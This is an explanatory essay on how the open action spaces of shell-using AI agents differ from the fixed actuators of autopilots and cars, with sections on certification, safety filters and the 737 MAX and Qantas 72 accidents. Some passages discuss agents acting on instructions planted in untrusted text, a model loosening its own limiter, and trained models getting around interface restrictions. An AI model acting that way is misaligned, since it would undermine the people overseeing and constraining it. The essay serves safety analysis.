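# Fixed Actuators and Open-Ended Action in Autonomous Systems

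## What separates a fixed actuator from an open action space?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts on its surroundings without a person choosing each action. The Sperry Corporation built the first gyroscopic autopilot for aircraft in 1912, and automatic controllers now also run factories and power stations. AI agents are a much newer kind of autonomous system. They are programs that use a language model, a system trained to predict how a text continues, to operate other software on a user's behalf. An autopilot acts only through a few parts, whose range its designers fixed and analysed before it flew. An agent with access to a computer's command line, however, can write new programs, install tools and obtain passwords or money that nobody listed in advance. It is an open question whether this freedom of means is what makes the risk from agents new, and answering it requires exact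 terms.

### An autopilot and a coding agent

When a Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft, cruises level with its autopilot holding altitude, the aircraft is what control engineers call the *plant*, the system under control. Sensors measure the quantity of interest, here air pressure, which indicates height. The *controller* processes the sensor signals and drives the *actuators*, the components that act on the plant, according to a rule called the control law. *Components of a Control System*, a University of Illinois lecture slide, gives these standard definitions. The actuator here is a servo, an electric device that moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, calls servos the "muscle" of the system.

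Suppose a gust lifts the nose. The aircraft's attitude now differs from the reference, and the difference appears as an error voltage. In the sequence that Avionics News (2022) describes, an amplifier raises this voltage until it can start the servo, the elevator deflects, and the aircraft rotates nose-down until the error voltage disappears. Each movement of the aircraft changes the sensor signal, which changes the next command. That circle is *feedback*. The most common control law computes the command u from the error e in three terms:

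u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t)dt + K₃·de(t)/dt

The engineer tunes the constants K. The first term responds to the present error, the integral removes a lasting offset, and the derivative accounts for where the error is heading. More than 90 percent of process control loops in manufacturing and utilities use this law or a simplified form of it, according to IEEE's reference page *Feedback control*. Whatever the error, the formula produces only a number for an actuator.

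Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. On each pass, it chooses *tool calls*, which are structured requests carried out by surrounding software called the harness, and then reads the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a harness as defining, at a minimum, the available actions, the format of observations, how much of the history the model receives and the rule for stopping. In this example, the harness offers a single tool, a shell, which passes typed commands to the operating system to execute. The model first emits a call to run the tests, and the harness executes it and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then emits commands to open the faulty file, rewrite a line and run the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass.

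The two loops are alike so far, with the failing test corresponding to the error voltage and the programmer's computer to the plant. They differ when something unplanned comes up, such as a missing software library. The model can issue a command that downloads the library from a public archive, and a stranger's code then runs on the programmer's machine. The autopilot has no comparable ability. The FAA notes that a pilot using it to follow a chain of radio beacons must still tune each new beacon by hand, because the autopilot's navigation function cannot operate the receiver. Some flight management computers can tune beacons, but only because a manufacturer built in that connection.

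### Outputs, interface and reachable set

The *action space* of a system is the set of actions it can take. The term does not distinguish between the outputs the system can emit, the interface that interprets them, and the *reachable set*, which is all the states the system can bring about from its starting state.

| | Autopilot holding altitude | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Commands to a servo | Strings of text |
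| Interface | Servo, cable, elevator | Harness, shell, operating system |
| Reachable set | Positions, speeds and attitudes of one aircraft | States of every file, program and remote service that the commands can affect |

Engineers can write down the set of states that a physical plant can reach. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses the standard form dx/dt = f(x, u, w), where x is the state of the plant, u is the control input and w is the disturbances, such as gusts. If U is the range of inputs the actuator allows, the reachable set from a starting state x₀ is every state the plant can reach using inputs within U.

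For the Cessna 172R, U is public. EASA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (2025), issued by the European aviation regulator, gives the elevator's travel as 28 degrees up and 23 degrees down, with a tolerance of one degree. It also sets a never-exceed speed of 163 knots, a maximum take-off mass of 1,111 kilograms and a permitted range for the centre of gravity. Such limits define the *certified envelope*, the conditions in which the manufacturer has satisfied a regulator that the aircraft behaves safely. Designers can also impose an *authority limit*, a cap on how far or how fast a controller may move an actuator, which may be tighter than the mechanical stops.

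The reachable set is larger than the envelope. The FAA warns that the aircraft "will fly itself into a stall" (the wing loses its lift) if the pilot commands a climb steeper than the engine can support. A fixed actuator therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it does give the engineer a reachable set with a short description, consisting of a handful of physical quantities for one aircraft and the known equations that connect them. Those equations don't cover damage to whatever the aircraft hits, though that damage has the same cause.

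*Agentic Software* (2026) writes the corresponding formula for an agent as s₍ₜ₊₁₎ ← exec(aₜ), meaning that the next state is whatever results from executing the action. Engineers can measure much of f in a wind tunnel, but no comparable measurement exists for exec, which covers every program the computer can run and every other machine that responds to it.

### Why the number of outputs is the wrong measure

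An open action space differs from a fixed actuator in the range of effects its actions can have. The elevator can take infinitely many angles between its stops, but its effects stay within bounds. A language model has fewer options in one sense, because it picks each piece of text, or token, from a finite vocabulary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of the model Llama-3 has about 128,000 entries. Yet once something executes the text, the effects of the tokens have no evident bound.

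Counting whole commands seems to correct this, though the count is still only a rough hint. The basic computer character set has 95 printable characters, so a model could send a shell 95¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷, different 100-character strings. A menu of six tools that take no arguments allows six calls. But nearly all of those strings are gibberish, for which the shell returns an error message, and many of the others do the same thing in different spellings.

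A small menu of actions can also be open-ended. For example, a menu might have only three calls, none of which takes an argument: add a 0 to a file, add a 1 to the file, and run the file. With enough steps, a system can use these calls to write and run any program that the machine can hold. A chat window, by contrast, accepts all 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ strings but only displays them. For safety purposes, the size of an action space depends on what the interpreter does with an output and what the interpreter can change.

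The same model can have a closed action space in one product and an open one in another, because developers can restrict what it does without altering the model itself. They can narrow its outputs through constrained decoding, which masks any token that would break a prescribed grammar. This is the closest thing a language model has to a mechanical stop. They can also narrow the interface by limiting which tools the model is offered. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness in which a subordinate agent receives descriptions of only the tools on its allowlist.

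### Composition, extension and acquisition

An action space is *open* when nobody can list its actions and their effects in advance, because the system can compose or acquire new actions. It can be open in three ways, which call for different limits.

*Composition* means building a new action out of existing ones, especially by writing code. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces a shift in agent design from predefined function calls towards executable scripts and the operation of ordinary graphical interfaces. *Agentic Software* treats generated code as a "transient artifact", created and discarded as needed, so a script may exist for only one step. Composition by itself only recombines powers that the interface already has. For example, a script that runs under a user's account can delete only the files that the account is allowed to delete, unless there is a security flaw.

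*Extension* means making or installing a tool that stays available for later steps, such as a downloaded library or a small program that the agent saves and calls again the next day. An inspection of the agent's tools may therefore be out of date a day later.

*Acquisition* brings in something from outside: access, money, computing power or the help of others. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe an agent that is told to get its user a cinema ticket, checks the listings and reviews, and then buys one. The agent cannot write a script that gives it control of the cinema's seats, but it can pay for a seat. People can also supply the missing actuator, as when an assistant built into smart glasses gives instructions and the wearer does the physical work.

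What an agent can acquire depends on its *affordances*, the opportunities for action that an environment offers to a particular system. A password left in a configuration file is an affordance for an agent that can read files and has learned what passwords are for, but not for an autopilot. Identifying affordances therefore requires examining the system as well as its environment.

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *DynaSaur*, put the contrast between closed and open action spaces into mathematics. Most existing work, they observe, gives an agent a finite set of predefined actions, A = {a₁, …, aₙ}. A transition function T assigns to each pair of state and action a probability distribution over the states that may follow:

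T : S × A → P(S)

They replace A with a potentially infinite set A∗ of all the actions the agent could propose, each a Python function. At step t the agent may propose any aₜ in A∗, either entirely new or composed from earlier actions, and the set of actions so far is Aₜ = {a₁, a₂, …, aₜ}. The transition function becomes T : S × A∗ → P(S). The system they built on this definition places no constraint on what the agent may interact with.

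With six actions, an engineer can try each one in a range of states and record what follows. With A∗, the function T is still defined mathematically, but nobody can tabulate its values. The difficulty lies in finding out what each action does, rather than in the infinite number of actions. A computer could print every possible Python function in order of length, but the list would not show what each function does when it runs.

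The formalism represents the three kinds of openness differently. Composition is present from the first step because A∗ already contains every program. Extension is the growth of Aₜ. Acquisition changes the state in which programs run without adding any member to A∗. For example, the function that logs in to a database has the same text before and after the agent obtains the password. A reviewer who examined every proposed action but not the credentials the agent already held therefore couldn't tell whether a login would fail or succeed.

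### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime by a narrow symbolic protocol of text and function calls. The name alludes to Descartes' separation of mind and body, but the paper uses it to label an architecture and makes no claim about minds. The core produces plans, chooses tools and supplies their arguments. The runtime holds most of what control engineers would look for in a controller: which tools exist, what counts as success, when to retry, when to stop and what to remember. The core has access only to the settings that the runtime writes into its input.

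The cut is useful for limiting an agent because every action has to cross it in a form that software can read. Operators can log the traffic, remove tools, cap the rate of calls or confine execution to an isolated environment. They can also install a *runtime shield*, or safety filter, which checks actions between a controller and the world and lets through only permitted ones.

An open action space makes an agent's capabilities harder to test. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points to evidence that apparently superficial changes in prompt format or tool description can materially change behaviour. A poor interface may hide what a model can do, so that a minor repair to the runtime greatly increases the agent's capability, and a developer who tested the agent before the repair will have measured a different system. By contrast, changing the format of an autopilot's display does not let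 the aircraft's elevator travel further.

The paper also qualifies its account of the interface as a limit in two ways. First, a system without tools can still influence events through the people who take its advice, so removing its tools reduces what it can bring about but doesn't eliminate it. Second, as developers train models on the outcomes of long sequences of tool calls, decisions about which tool to use, how to recover and when to stop move from the runtime into the model. The paper predicts that this shift will continue unless someone resists it. It argues that restrictions at the interface would still bound what an agent can do but could not replace sound goals, because the trained model would increasingly determine how the agent interprets the restrictions and perhaps gets around them.

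### Which difference could make a risk new?

Some of the contrasts that writers on AI safety draw between agents and chatbots do not distinguish agents from autopilots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes the risks of action as "qualitatively different" from those of generating text. A filter can withhold a harmful sentence, but nobody can unsend an e-mail, and an agent's actions change the environment on which its later reasoning depends. Autopilots share both features, since a crash is also irreversible and every autopilot works by feedback through its environment. Another item on the same list better distinguishes agents from autopilots. Agents take in untrusted text from many sources and can act directly on instructions planted in it, whereas a faulty altimeter can give an autopilot a false height but cannot change its task.

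A system's means of action are also distinct from the controller that uses them. Eslami and Yu reserve "autonomy" for a system that acts without outside intervention under a fixed control law, and "agency" for one that can modify its own parameters, strategies, workflow or objectives while it runs. They rank systems on five levels, from following a fixed policy to redesigning goals and control structure. At every level, though, the input u enters the same plant, and they assume that the library of tools is fixed before deployment. A fifth-level controller could therefore control only a single elevator servo, while a ten-line script that learns nothing can have shell access and an administrator's password.

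Flexible control and open means can thus occur separately, but AI agents combine them. Chai and Railton explain that people want this combination because nobody can specify every step of a complicated task beforehand, so the user states the goal and lets the system find the means. The danger might then come from composition, extension or acquisition, from the capacities of the model that selects among them, or only from the pairing of the two. It might also be a danger that already existed in more familiar systems. Which of these differences, if any, makes a risk new?

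## How does certification limit what a controller can do?

To get an aircraft's automatic controls approved, a manufacturer uses the actuators' fixed range and the aircraft's flight envelope to show that dangerous outcomes are either impossible or rare enough. This argument can be a mathematical proof for a simple machine, but for an airliner it combines calculation, testing and rules about how engineers write the software.

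### Building the safety claim

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped lorry. An engineer can argue in five steps that the car will not hit it.

1. List the permitted inputs. The controller can command any deceleration u from −2 m/s², which is gentle acceleration, to 5 m/s², which is full braking. This range is the set U.
2. Model the plant. The state x consists of the distance to the lorry, d, and the car's speed, v. Distance shrinks at the rate v, and speed falls at the rate u. These two rules make up the function f in dx/dt = f(x, u).
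3. Bound the disturbances. The road is level and dry, and the tyres deliver whatever deceleration the controller commands.
4. Define the unsafe states. Here they are the states in which d has fallen to zero and the car is still moving.
5. Show that the controlled car cannot reach an unsafe state, or that it does so with an acceptably small probability.

The fifth step allows some inputs to be harmful. A car that keeps accelerating will hit the lorry, so the proof has to cover the controller's rule for choosing among its inputs. Engineers look for an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it starts inside. The set must exclude both unsafe states and states from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m from the lorry, has not hit anything yet, but no input in U can prevent the crash.

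The boundary of the invariant set follows from the stopping distance, v²/2a, where a is the strongest available braking. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The spare distance is therefore

h(x) = d − v²/2a

and the car is inside the set as long as h(x) is zero or more. A *control barrier function* is a function like h for which, at every state in the set, the controller has at least one input in U that satisfies

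dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and more slowly as it approaches zero. At the boundary, where h is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so the margin cannot shrink. If α(h) = γh for some constant γ, the margin can't fall below h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. When there are disturbances, the inequality must hold for the worst one within the stated bounds.

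For the car, dh/dt works out as −v(1 − u/a). With γ set at 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition gives the following minimum braking:

| Distance to lorry | Spare distance h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | None; any command in U is acceptable |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² (the car may coast) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter can enforce this table. If the controller's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a simple formula or a neural network, because either can only output a number in U.

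The proof holds only if its third step is true. If the road is wet and allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop. At 40 m, the filter commands full braking and calculates that the margin is holding steady at zero, but the margin is actually shrinking at 10 m/s. The car strikes the lorry at about 14 m/s, with half its kinetic energy left. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is false on that road because the premise about braking is false. The engineer could redo the proof with the lower figure, but the car would then have to slow to 14 m/s wherever it can see only 40 m ahead. A half-second delay between detecting the lorry and braking would add another 10 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s.

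### Authority limits and envelope protection

Aircraft designers restrict controllers in two main ways. One is an authority limit, which shrinks U itself. Suppose a fault drives an elevator servo steadily in one direction, and the pilot needs three seconds to notice and disconnect it. If the servo can move the elevator by only one degree per second, the fault moves it at most three degrees, and engineers can calculate or test how that affects the aircraft. The limit holds whatever the controller does, so engineers don't have to predict the fault.

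American rules for airliners are based on this kind of reasoning. Section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations forbids an autopilot to produce hazardous loads or hazardous departures from the flight path, even when it malfunctions, assuming that the pilot begins to correct it within a reasonable time. Limiting the size of each movement does not limit the total if software can repeat the movement, and this contributed to the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

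*Flight envelope protection* restricts commands according to the state of the aircraft, without reducing the strength of the actuators. On the Airbus A320, an airliner that entered service in 1988, computers process the pilot's sidestick commands before they reach the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers limit the bank angle to 67 degrees and, with the flaps retracted, the load to 2.5 times gravity. A level turn at 67 degrees produces about that load, since the load in a level turn is 1/cos(bank angle). On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavier near the limits, but a determined pilot can still exceed them.

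Envelope protection permits more than an authority limit does, because it can allow a large elevator movement at low speed, where it may be harmless, and block the same movement at high speed, where it may be destructive. But it needs accurate data about the aircraft's state. When an A320's computers detect unreliable sensor data, they switch to control laws with fewer protections, because a protection that acts on a false airspeed could itself cause harm.

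### One in a billion

Parts break, so no manufacturer can prove that an airliner will never reach an unsafe state. The fifth step of the claim therefore takes its probabilistic form. Section 25.1309 is the general safety rule for airliner equipment. The FAA's guidance on it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by severity and limits how often each may occur.

| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
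|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It therefore allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

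10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The billion-hour figure thus applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours. A single condition at its limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring during the fleet's life. A hundred such conditions, all at their limits, would produce nine disasters on average. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because service experience has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable.

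Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, with narrow exceptions. Designers therefore use backups, so that a catastrophe requires more than one failure. If a backup part is broken without anyone knowing on one flight in 1,000, and the main part fails once in a million hours, the probability of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and a single fire or design error can disable both parts. Applicants therefore have to look for common causes and can't assume that there are none.

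For some hazards, the FAA does not use probabilities. The circumstances in which an airliner's brakes might fail are so varied that the agency does not think the frequency or the outcome can be analyzed in a structured way. A different rule limits the effect instead, requiring that no single failure in the brake system more than double the stopping distance. This is a useful precedent for limiting a system in situations that nobody can list. The approach works for brakes because a single number, the stopping distance, describes the relevant effect.

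Design errors need yet another treatment, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Testing alone can't show that the target is met, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA notes that engineers used to find errors in simple systems through exhaustive testing, but may be unable even to determine all the states of a complex one. It accepts *development assurance* instead, in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The work is more rigorous where a failure would do more damage, and the level required can also depend on the aircraft's size. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, a function whose failure would be catastrophic requires level A, the highest assurance level, on a large passenger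 aircraft, but may require only level C on many small ones.

The one-in-a-billion claim for an airliner is partly a calculation and partly a judgement that a careful process has left no disastrous error. The FAA acknowledges this, and it also treats crew errors as impossible to quantify yet. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the agency to make manufacturers document pilot response times more clearly.

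The claim also applies only to the aircraft the regulator approved. The analysis covers turbulence, lightning and icing up to the severities that certification standards set. A manufacturer that later modifies a system must at least assess whether the old safety analysis still holds.

### Operating conditions and fallback controllers

Road vehicles meet more varied conditions than aircraft do, so their designers restrict the conditions under which the safety claim applies. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International, the engineering body that standardised the term, treats it as part of the description of any automated driving feature. The restriction corresponds to the third step of the safety claim, and it allows a developer that can't prove a car is safe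 on ice to exclude icy roads from the domain.

UN Regulation No. 157 allows automated lane keeping systems to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It also requires the system to avoid hitting a car that cuts in front of it when the gap exceeds a threshold. Converted from time to distance, that threshold is v²/(2 × 6) + 0.35v, where v is the closing speed. This is the stopping-distance formula again, with an assumed braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 12 m.

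A domain excludes some conditions, but it doesn't make the controller correct in the rest. In December 2025, an American regulator disclosed that the driverless taxi operator Waymo had recalled vehicles because a software fault could make them drive past stopped school buses (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026, *Assured Autonomy*). Stopped school buses are common on the streets these vehicles are built for.

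Engineers can also protect against errors inside the domain by adding a second, simpler controller. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. A complex controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, runs the plant most of the time. A monitor switches control to the simple controller, which engineers have verified, before the plant leaves the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe.

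In the braking example, the simple controller does nothing except brake fully. If the monitor checks the car every tenth of a second, it has to switch to the simple controller when the lorry is about 43 m away rather than 40 m. Before the next check, the complex controller could accelerate, using up another 2 m and lengthening the stopping distance. With that margin, and on a road that meets the assumptions, the car stops in time whatever the complex controller does.

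Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, apply the same division of labour to language models in physical control systems. The model acts as a slow supervisor that chooses settings θ, such as a target speed, every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller uses those settings at millisecond rates. They treat a wrong answer from the model as an error δ added to the ideal setting. If the controller's output changes smoothly with its settings, the error in its command is at most L‖δ‖, where L measures how sensitive the controller is to its settings. A bounded mistake by the model then causes a bounded disturbance, which control engineers know how to handle.

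This result is conditional, and Du and Chan call it a design template, not a theorem. Someone still has to establish how large δ can be, and they call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. They also let the model adjust constraints. If the safety filter enforces those same constraints, a mistaken model can loosen its own limit, so the filter needs some limits that the model can't change.

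Dai and colleagues similarly argue that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable constraints. In their view, a text generator with an external checker only proposes actions, so the guarantee has to come from a separate decision procedure that governs them. Such a procedure is available for a plant with a fixed set of inputs, but it is harder to say whether anyone can build one for an agent with a shell.

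### Learned components in aviation

Aviation regulators have not yet settled how to approve controllers that engineers train rather than program. In conventional certification, developers trace each software function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. A neural network has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement. Its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training to fit data, so an assessor has to examine the data, the training and the range of conditions the data represent.

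In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem, which SAE calls G-34 and EUROCAE calls WG-114. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, was a gap analysis of why developers can't rely on the existing standards for AI. Since then, the committee has mainly worked on a standard for systems that contain machine learning, to be called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. Once it is published, companies could use it to show a regulator that they have met the rules.

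The standard is late. EUROCAE had aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, but in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they expected publication in June 2026. The annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026, after a public consultation on a mature draft had drawn extensive comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for June 2027. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to train a controller, so the delay matters for learned components that would steer an aircraft.

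In Europe, binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, citing the draft of ED-324, and took comments until March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to those comments. The proposal sets out general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal is meant to adapt those standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA's guidance on machine learning had also been limited to Levels 1 and 2, but in June 2026 the agency extended it to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent.

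The FAA is also developing guidance. Its 2024 roadmap on AI distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. A fixed network at least remains the system the regulator examined. The cockpit product among the finalists in EASA's September 2026 competition is more modest than Level 3 or a learned autopilot. It organises information and compares options for the crew, and its maker says the pilot makes the decisions.

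The main obstacle to certifying a neural network is the lack of a list of requirements that explains its output. EUROCAE's description of its working group says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but engineers can run a trained network so that the same input always gives the same output, and they would still lack that list. This obstacle lies in the controller, and an authority limit or a verified fallback constrains a neural network as it would any other controller. Giving a controller new means of action creates a different problem because it changes the inputs and the plant.

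### The assumptions and what openness removes

The safety claim depends on assumptions that are usually taken for granted in a car or an aircraft. The agent in the right-hand column has a shell, a network connection and no isolation from other systems.

| Assumption | Car approaching a lorry | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the inputs and what each one does | One number between −2 and 5 m/s² | Removed: the agent can compose programs that nobody has analysed |
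| The model includes everything that the inputs affect | One distance and one speed | Removed: commands can change remote machines, accounts and people's decisions |
| The system stays as it was at approval | The same brakes throughout | Removed: the agent can install tools and obtain passwords |
| The controller cannot alter its own limiter | Braking cannot rewrite the filter | Removed if the limiter runs where the agent can change files |
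| A safe fallback is always available | Full braking | Weakened: stopping the agent does not stop programs it has started or recall money it has sent |
| Disturbances stay within known bounds | A dry, level road | Weakened: the agent can bring in new disturbances by downloading other people's code |
| Sensors report the state accurately and in time | Radar measures the distance | Weakened: nobody measures the state of every system that the agent can reach |
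| Someone can define the unsafe states | The car hits the lorry | Kept for narrow claims, such as "this file never changes" |

The first three rows correspond to composition, acquisition and extension, which together remove U and f. Without these, the engineer can't calculate a reachable set or check the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), which requires knowing how an input changes h. A more accurate or better-behaved model would make a harmful command less likely, but it would not supply the missing function f.

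The fourth row depends on how the developer arranges the software. An elevator cannot physically reach the computer that limits it, but an agent's commands run on a computer, and the program that restricts them may be a file on the same machine. A developer can move that program elsewhere and cut the network connection, which reduces what the agent can affect and restores part of the missing description.

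The assumptions about fallbacks, disturbances and sensors can easily fail even when the actuators never change. A wet road is enough to invalidate the proof for the car, and a false reading from one sensor can make an aircraft's protective system work against its pilots.

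## How have controllers with fixed actuators still caused disasters?

Official investigators have reconstructed three cases in which an automatic controller did serious harm through a single kind of action that its designers knew about from the start. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, an Airbus A330 pitched down in mid-cruise, and a brokerage firm lost more than $460 million. None of these controllers gained a new means of action, so the cases test whether limiting a system's means of action makes it safe.

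### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. Its only action was to push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface to which the elevator is hinged. It did this when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too high.

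In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees per activation. During flight testing, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where the slower airflow makes the tail less effective, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the original requirement for a second signal, an unusually high load on the aircraft. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, later found that MCAS relied too heavily on a single input, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

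On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Each time, the captain trimmed the stabiliser back with the switch on his control wheel. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively, 346 in total (AirInsight, 2019).

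A limit on each activation doesn't limit their sum. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by a degrees and the pilots then reverse c degrees of that movement, the stabiliser has moved after n rounds by

n × (a − c)

MCAS would stop after one activation if nobody touched the trim switch. But using the switch reset the function, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still high. A small correction therefore left most of the stabiliser movement in place and allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. The Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder captured this on a scale where zero is roughly the nose-down end of the stabiliser's range.

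| Event | Movement | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Before MCAS activates | – | 4.6° |
| MCAS activates | −2.5° | 2.1° |
| Pilots trim nose-up | +0.3° | 2.4° |
| MCAS activates, until the pilots interrupt it | −2.0° | 0.4° |
| Pilots trim nose-up | +1.9° | 2.3° |
| Pilots cut power to the trim motor, and MCAS commands again | None | About 2.3° |
| Power returns and MCAS activates | −1.3° | 1.0° |

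MCAS never exceeded 2.5 degrees in one activation, but it moved the stabiliser 5.8 degrees in total.

Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the certification scale. As a result, the company did not test the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The assessment followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have travelled only 0.8 degrees by then. If the pilots reversed each movement promptly and completely, the stabiliser would return to its starting position each time, so repetition seemed to add no danger. The Lion Air crew took longer to respond. They were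 dealing with several warnings at once, and Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) reproduces a certification rule that uses the same three-second figure. It requires an aircraft at cruise speeds to stay controllable after its trim system has run for three seconds at the normal rate. A full MCAS activation lasts about nine seconds. The "major" rating also exempted MCAS from the ban on catastrophic single failures, so it could rely on one sensor. KNKT concluded, as quoted by Malaysiakini, that the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

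Boeing (2019) described a redesign in which MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors before it activates and activates only once in response to a false reading. The redesign also limits MCAS's movement to an amount that pilots can override with the control column. Because a false reading can trigger only one activation, the limit on each activation also limits the total movement.

### Qantas Flight 72

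The controller on Qantas Flight 72 had a tighter limit on its total movement, and everyone on board survived. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false values. Two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes the pitch-down to the aircraft's envelope protection.

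The flight control computers normally used the average of angle-of-attack readings 1 and 2, and compared all three readings to detect a false one. If reading 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of the three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third. This filter handled almost every false value, but it failed when one brief spike started the 1.2-second hold and a second was present when the hold ended.

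A spike of 50.6 degrees got through in this way. Averaged with the correct value of 2.3 degrees, it gave about 26 degrees, which would mean the aircraft was close to stalling. Two protective functions responded, one that could move the elevator by 4 degrees and another that could move it by 6. The computers added them together, so the elevator moved 10 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The nose-down movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

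Airbus had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s, when it redesigned the filter after a problem in flight testing. Its engineers had listed a pitch-down caused by a false high reading as a hazard, but they didn't find the sequence of spikes that could produce one. They didn't think to test for repeated spikes because nobody had seen an air data unit send them.

The ATSB judged a worse outcome very unlikely because the designers had restricted both functions near the ground. One works only above 65 percent of the speed of sound. Below 500 feet, the other activates only after two seconds of high readings, and by then the computers would have rejected a sensor that stayed wrong for one second. In simulations of the fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet.

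The ATSB therefore classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic. It was the only such event in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit for a hazardous effect. The accident injured more than a third of the people on board, yet it was consistent with the certified level of safety. A rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain, though, and the true rate could be several times higher.

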